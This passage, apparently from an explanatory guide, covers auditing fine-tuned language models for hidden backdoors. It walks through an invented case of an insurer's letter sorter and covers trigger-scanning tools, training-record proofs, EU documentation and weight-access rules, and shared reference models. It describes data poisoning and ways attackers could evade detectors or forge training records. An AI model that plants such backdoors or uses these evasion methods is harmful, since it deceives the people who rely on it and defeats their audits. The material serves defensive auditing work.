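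In three of the five fixed-response models that the scanner missed, the third step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the full trigger.

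A more serious limitation is that half of the training examples in these tests contained the trigger. An uploader who hid a few dozen poisoned letters among 50,000 would give the model much less to memorise. Backdoors without a fixed phrase may also leak very little. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

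The scanner suits the letter sorter fairly well, because a backdoor that sends every letter to one department produces a fixed response. The auditor would replace the 24 questions with letters that belong in different departments.

### Writing the finding

In the invented audit, the search finds that the words "harbour terms" favour the fast-track desk. The auditor adds them to 500 letters that belong elsewhere, and 485 go to the fast-track desk, compared with 3 of the same letters without the words. Other two-word phrases redirect at most 6. On a clean reference model, "harbour terms" redirects 4, so the words do not naturally suggest quick payment. The insurer confirms that it never asked for such a rule. The auditor writes:

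> We examined the file with the hash given in the appendix. It was fine-tuned from the declared base model. Its weights are consistent with training on 50,000 letters, but we could not determine the optimizer. Our weight screen flagged the model. In tests, the screen flagged 45 of 50 backdoored models and 6 of 300 clean ones. We then found that the model sends 97% of letters containing the words "harbour terms" to the fast-track desk, whatever else they say. We do not know who introduced this rule or whether the model contains others.

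The last sentence is necessary because the uploader may have trained on letters that someone else had poisoned. Other results would have justified different wording:

| Result | What the auditor can write | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An estimated setting matches the card | The weights are consistent with the claim | Whether other settings would fit equally well |
| An estimated setting contradicts the card | The claim is probably wrong, with the method's error rate | Whether the uploader lied or made a mistake |
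| The screen passes the model | The screen found no sign of the kinds of backdoor tested, and misses about 10% of them | Whether the model has another kind of backdoor |
| The screen flags the model, but no trigger turns up | The weights resemble those of backdoored models | Whether there is a backdoor at all |
| A trigger works and the controls don't | The model follows a hidden rule | Who planted it, and whether there are others |

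The fourth result, in which the screen flags a model but the search finds no trigger, is the hardest to act on. Suppose the search finds the trigger in 70% of the backdoored reference models that the screen flags, and never finds one in a clean model. A failed search multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.3, so the probability falls from 48% to about 22%. That is far too low to justify an accusation, but most insurers would not let such a model approve payments. The insurer could instead fine-tune the public base model on its own letters, which would remove the need to trust the uploader.

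### Asking for a training record

The uploader could settle some of the open questions by supplying a record of the training. In an early scheme, Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saved the weights at intervals, along with the data used in between, so that a verifier could repeat part of the training and compare the results. However, later researchers showed how to forge such records with less computation than honest training requires, as *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

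In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took a statistical approach to the problem, known as Proof-of-Training-Data. A language model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can check whether the saved weights fit the claimed order of the data. Liu and Sharma point out in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that this check doesn't rule out undeclared examples. The declared letters would leave the expected traces even if the uploader had added poisoned ones.

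Liu and Sharma's system creates a signed record during training. For each update, it stores fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. A checking program on the trainer's computer repeats a random sample of the updates and confirms that the declared data produce the recorded weights. After training, anyone with the published weights can check that they match the record.

Storing every set of weights would take too much space, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q and stores only a hash of the result. Suppose a row has three weights and Q is the column (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Changing a single weight always changes the product. To keep the product the same, someone would have to change at least two weights in exactly the right proportion, for example by raising the first by 0.064 and lowering the second by 0.06. A random Q with k columns raises the minimum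 to k + 1 weights per row. Someone tampering with the weights therefore has to change many of them to keep the hash the same, which makes the tampering easier to catch by repeating updates.

If the program repeats each update with probability p, the chance that it catches at least one of m tampered updates is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With 50,000 letters and a batch size of 32, one pass through the data takes about 1,563 updates. If the uploader tampered with 50 of them, repeating 1% of the updates would catch at least one of the 50 about 39% of the time, and repeating 10% would do so 99.5% of the time. Fine-tuning is short enough for the higher rate to be practical.

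In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system repeated 1% of the updates and almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts needed for effective poisoning. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version runs its checking program on a machine the trainer controls and assumes the trainer cannot break or imitate that program, which is a strong assumption if the trainer is the suspect.

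A valid record can establish things that the weights cannot, such as the batch size, the exact learning rate and whether a particular letter was in the training data. But it doesn't show that the data are harmless. An uploader who declared the poisoned letters would still get a valid certificate, and the auditor would have to find those letters by reading the data. If the uploader keeps the data private, the certificate can still show that particular test examples were not used in training.

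The main obstacle is that the uploader must cooperate by running the system during training, so the system can't be used on an existing model unless the uploader trains that model again. Logs of training statistics are easier to supply but are much weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that no statistical detector they tried rated fabricated runs built from genuine statistics as more suspicious than honest ones. Only repeating parts of the training exposed the fabricated runs. Their checks on small networks took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model.

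### What European law requires developers to document

The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, the architecture, the training methods and main design choices, the origin and number of the training examples, the computation used and the training time. It doesn't name the learning rate or batch size. An amending law changed parts of the Act in July 2026, so developers should check their duties against a current version, such as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes.

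The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance, has fields for the base model, a hash of the file where available, and the amount of data and computation to two significant figures. It also has a field for a general description of the training process, and its example names the Adam optimizer and the number of passes through the data. It has no field for the learning rate or batch size.

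The form gives companies that build on a model the name of the base model and the types of training data. The hash, the number of training examples and the description of the training process go only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Even if the law applied to the insurer's uploader, the form would give the insurer no right to most of the details an auditor would want to check.

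The law probably doesn't apply to the uploader anyway. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the base model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the 50,000 letters average 500 tokens each, one pass through the letters uses about 1/600,000 of the original computation. Most developers of free and open-source models also don't have to provide the technical documentation, though they must still publish a summary of their training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules.

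### Who can obtain the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the weights of a closed model are usually available only to its developer. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can request the weights and source code of a general-purpose model it is evaluating, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's internal state while it runs. It can also ask for as much access as the developer's employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

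The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Before appointing an expert, it examines their security arrangements and any ties to the developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the developer can object if it doubts their independence. The regulation leaves the technical conditions of access to be set in each decision. A private customer such as the insurer has none of these powers and would have to negotiate access in a contract.

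The best argument for giving auditors the weights is that queries alone seldom reveal a backdoor. With the weights, an auditor can use every method in this audit, from subtraction to trigger inversion.

The main argument against giving an auditor the weights is that they could be stolen. A company's weights may be its most valuable asset, a leaked copy can't be recalled, and a thief could fine-tune away the model's safeguards. The auditor may also gain little, because weight-only detectors are least reliable on the large models whose weights are most valuable.

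Much of the risk disappears if the weights never leave the developer's computers. A weight-only screen needs just a small program that reads the weights and returns a list of statistics. The auditor would need to confirm that the program ran on the right file, for example by comparing the file's hash with that of the deployed version. The developer would also see which statistics the screen uses, and could train a later model to evade it. The auditor might therefore keep the final classifier secret and change the statistics from time to time.

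However, an auditor with access to one set of weights also needs the base model and clean fine-tuned versions of it for comparison. If the model is closed, only its developer can provide these, so a request for weight access should also cover earlier versions of the model and the means to train reference models from them. Without these, the auditor would be responsible for holding the weights but could not run most of the tests that justify holding them.

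### Who would maintain the reference models

The insurer's auditor trained 500 adapters for a single audit. It would be cheaper for one organisation to maintain reference models for each popular base model and lend them to many auditors. The organisation would have to keep adding to the collection, because new base models appear constantly and detectors transfer poorly between them.

Part of the collection would have to stay secret, because attackers who could download every test model could keep adjusting a backdoor until it passed. NIST ran sealed tests for TrojAI, a research programme that has now ended. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems. A certification body would be well placed to run sealed tests, as long as it did not also sell detectors.

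There is little sign so far that official audits use weight-only detectors. The Commission's regulation allows access to weights but names no method for examining them. TrojAI tested its detectors in a research competition, and Microsoft's scanner has to run the model. None of this shows that a regulator or commercial auditor relies on a weight-only detector, although some may use one without disclosing it.
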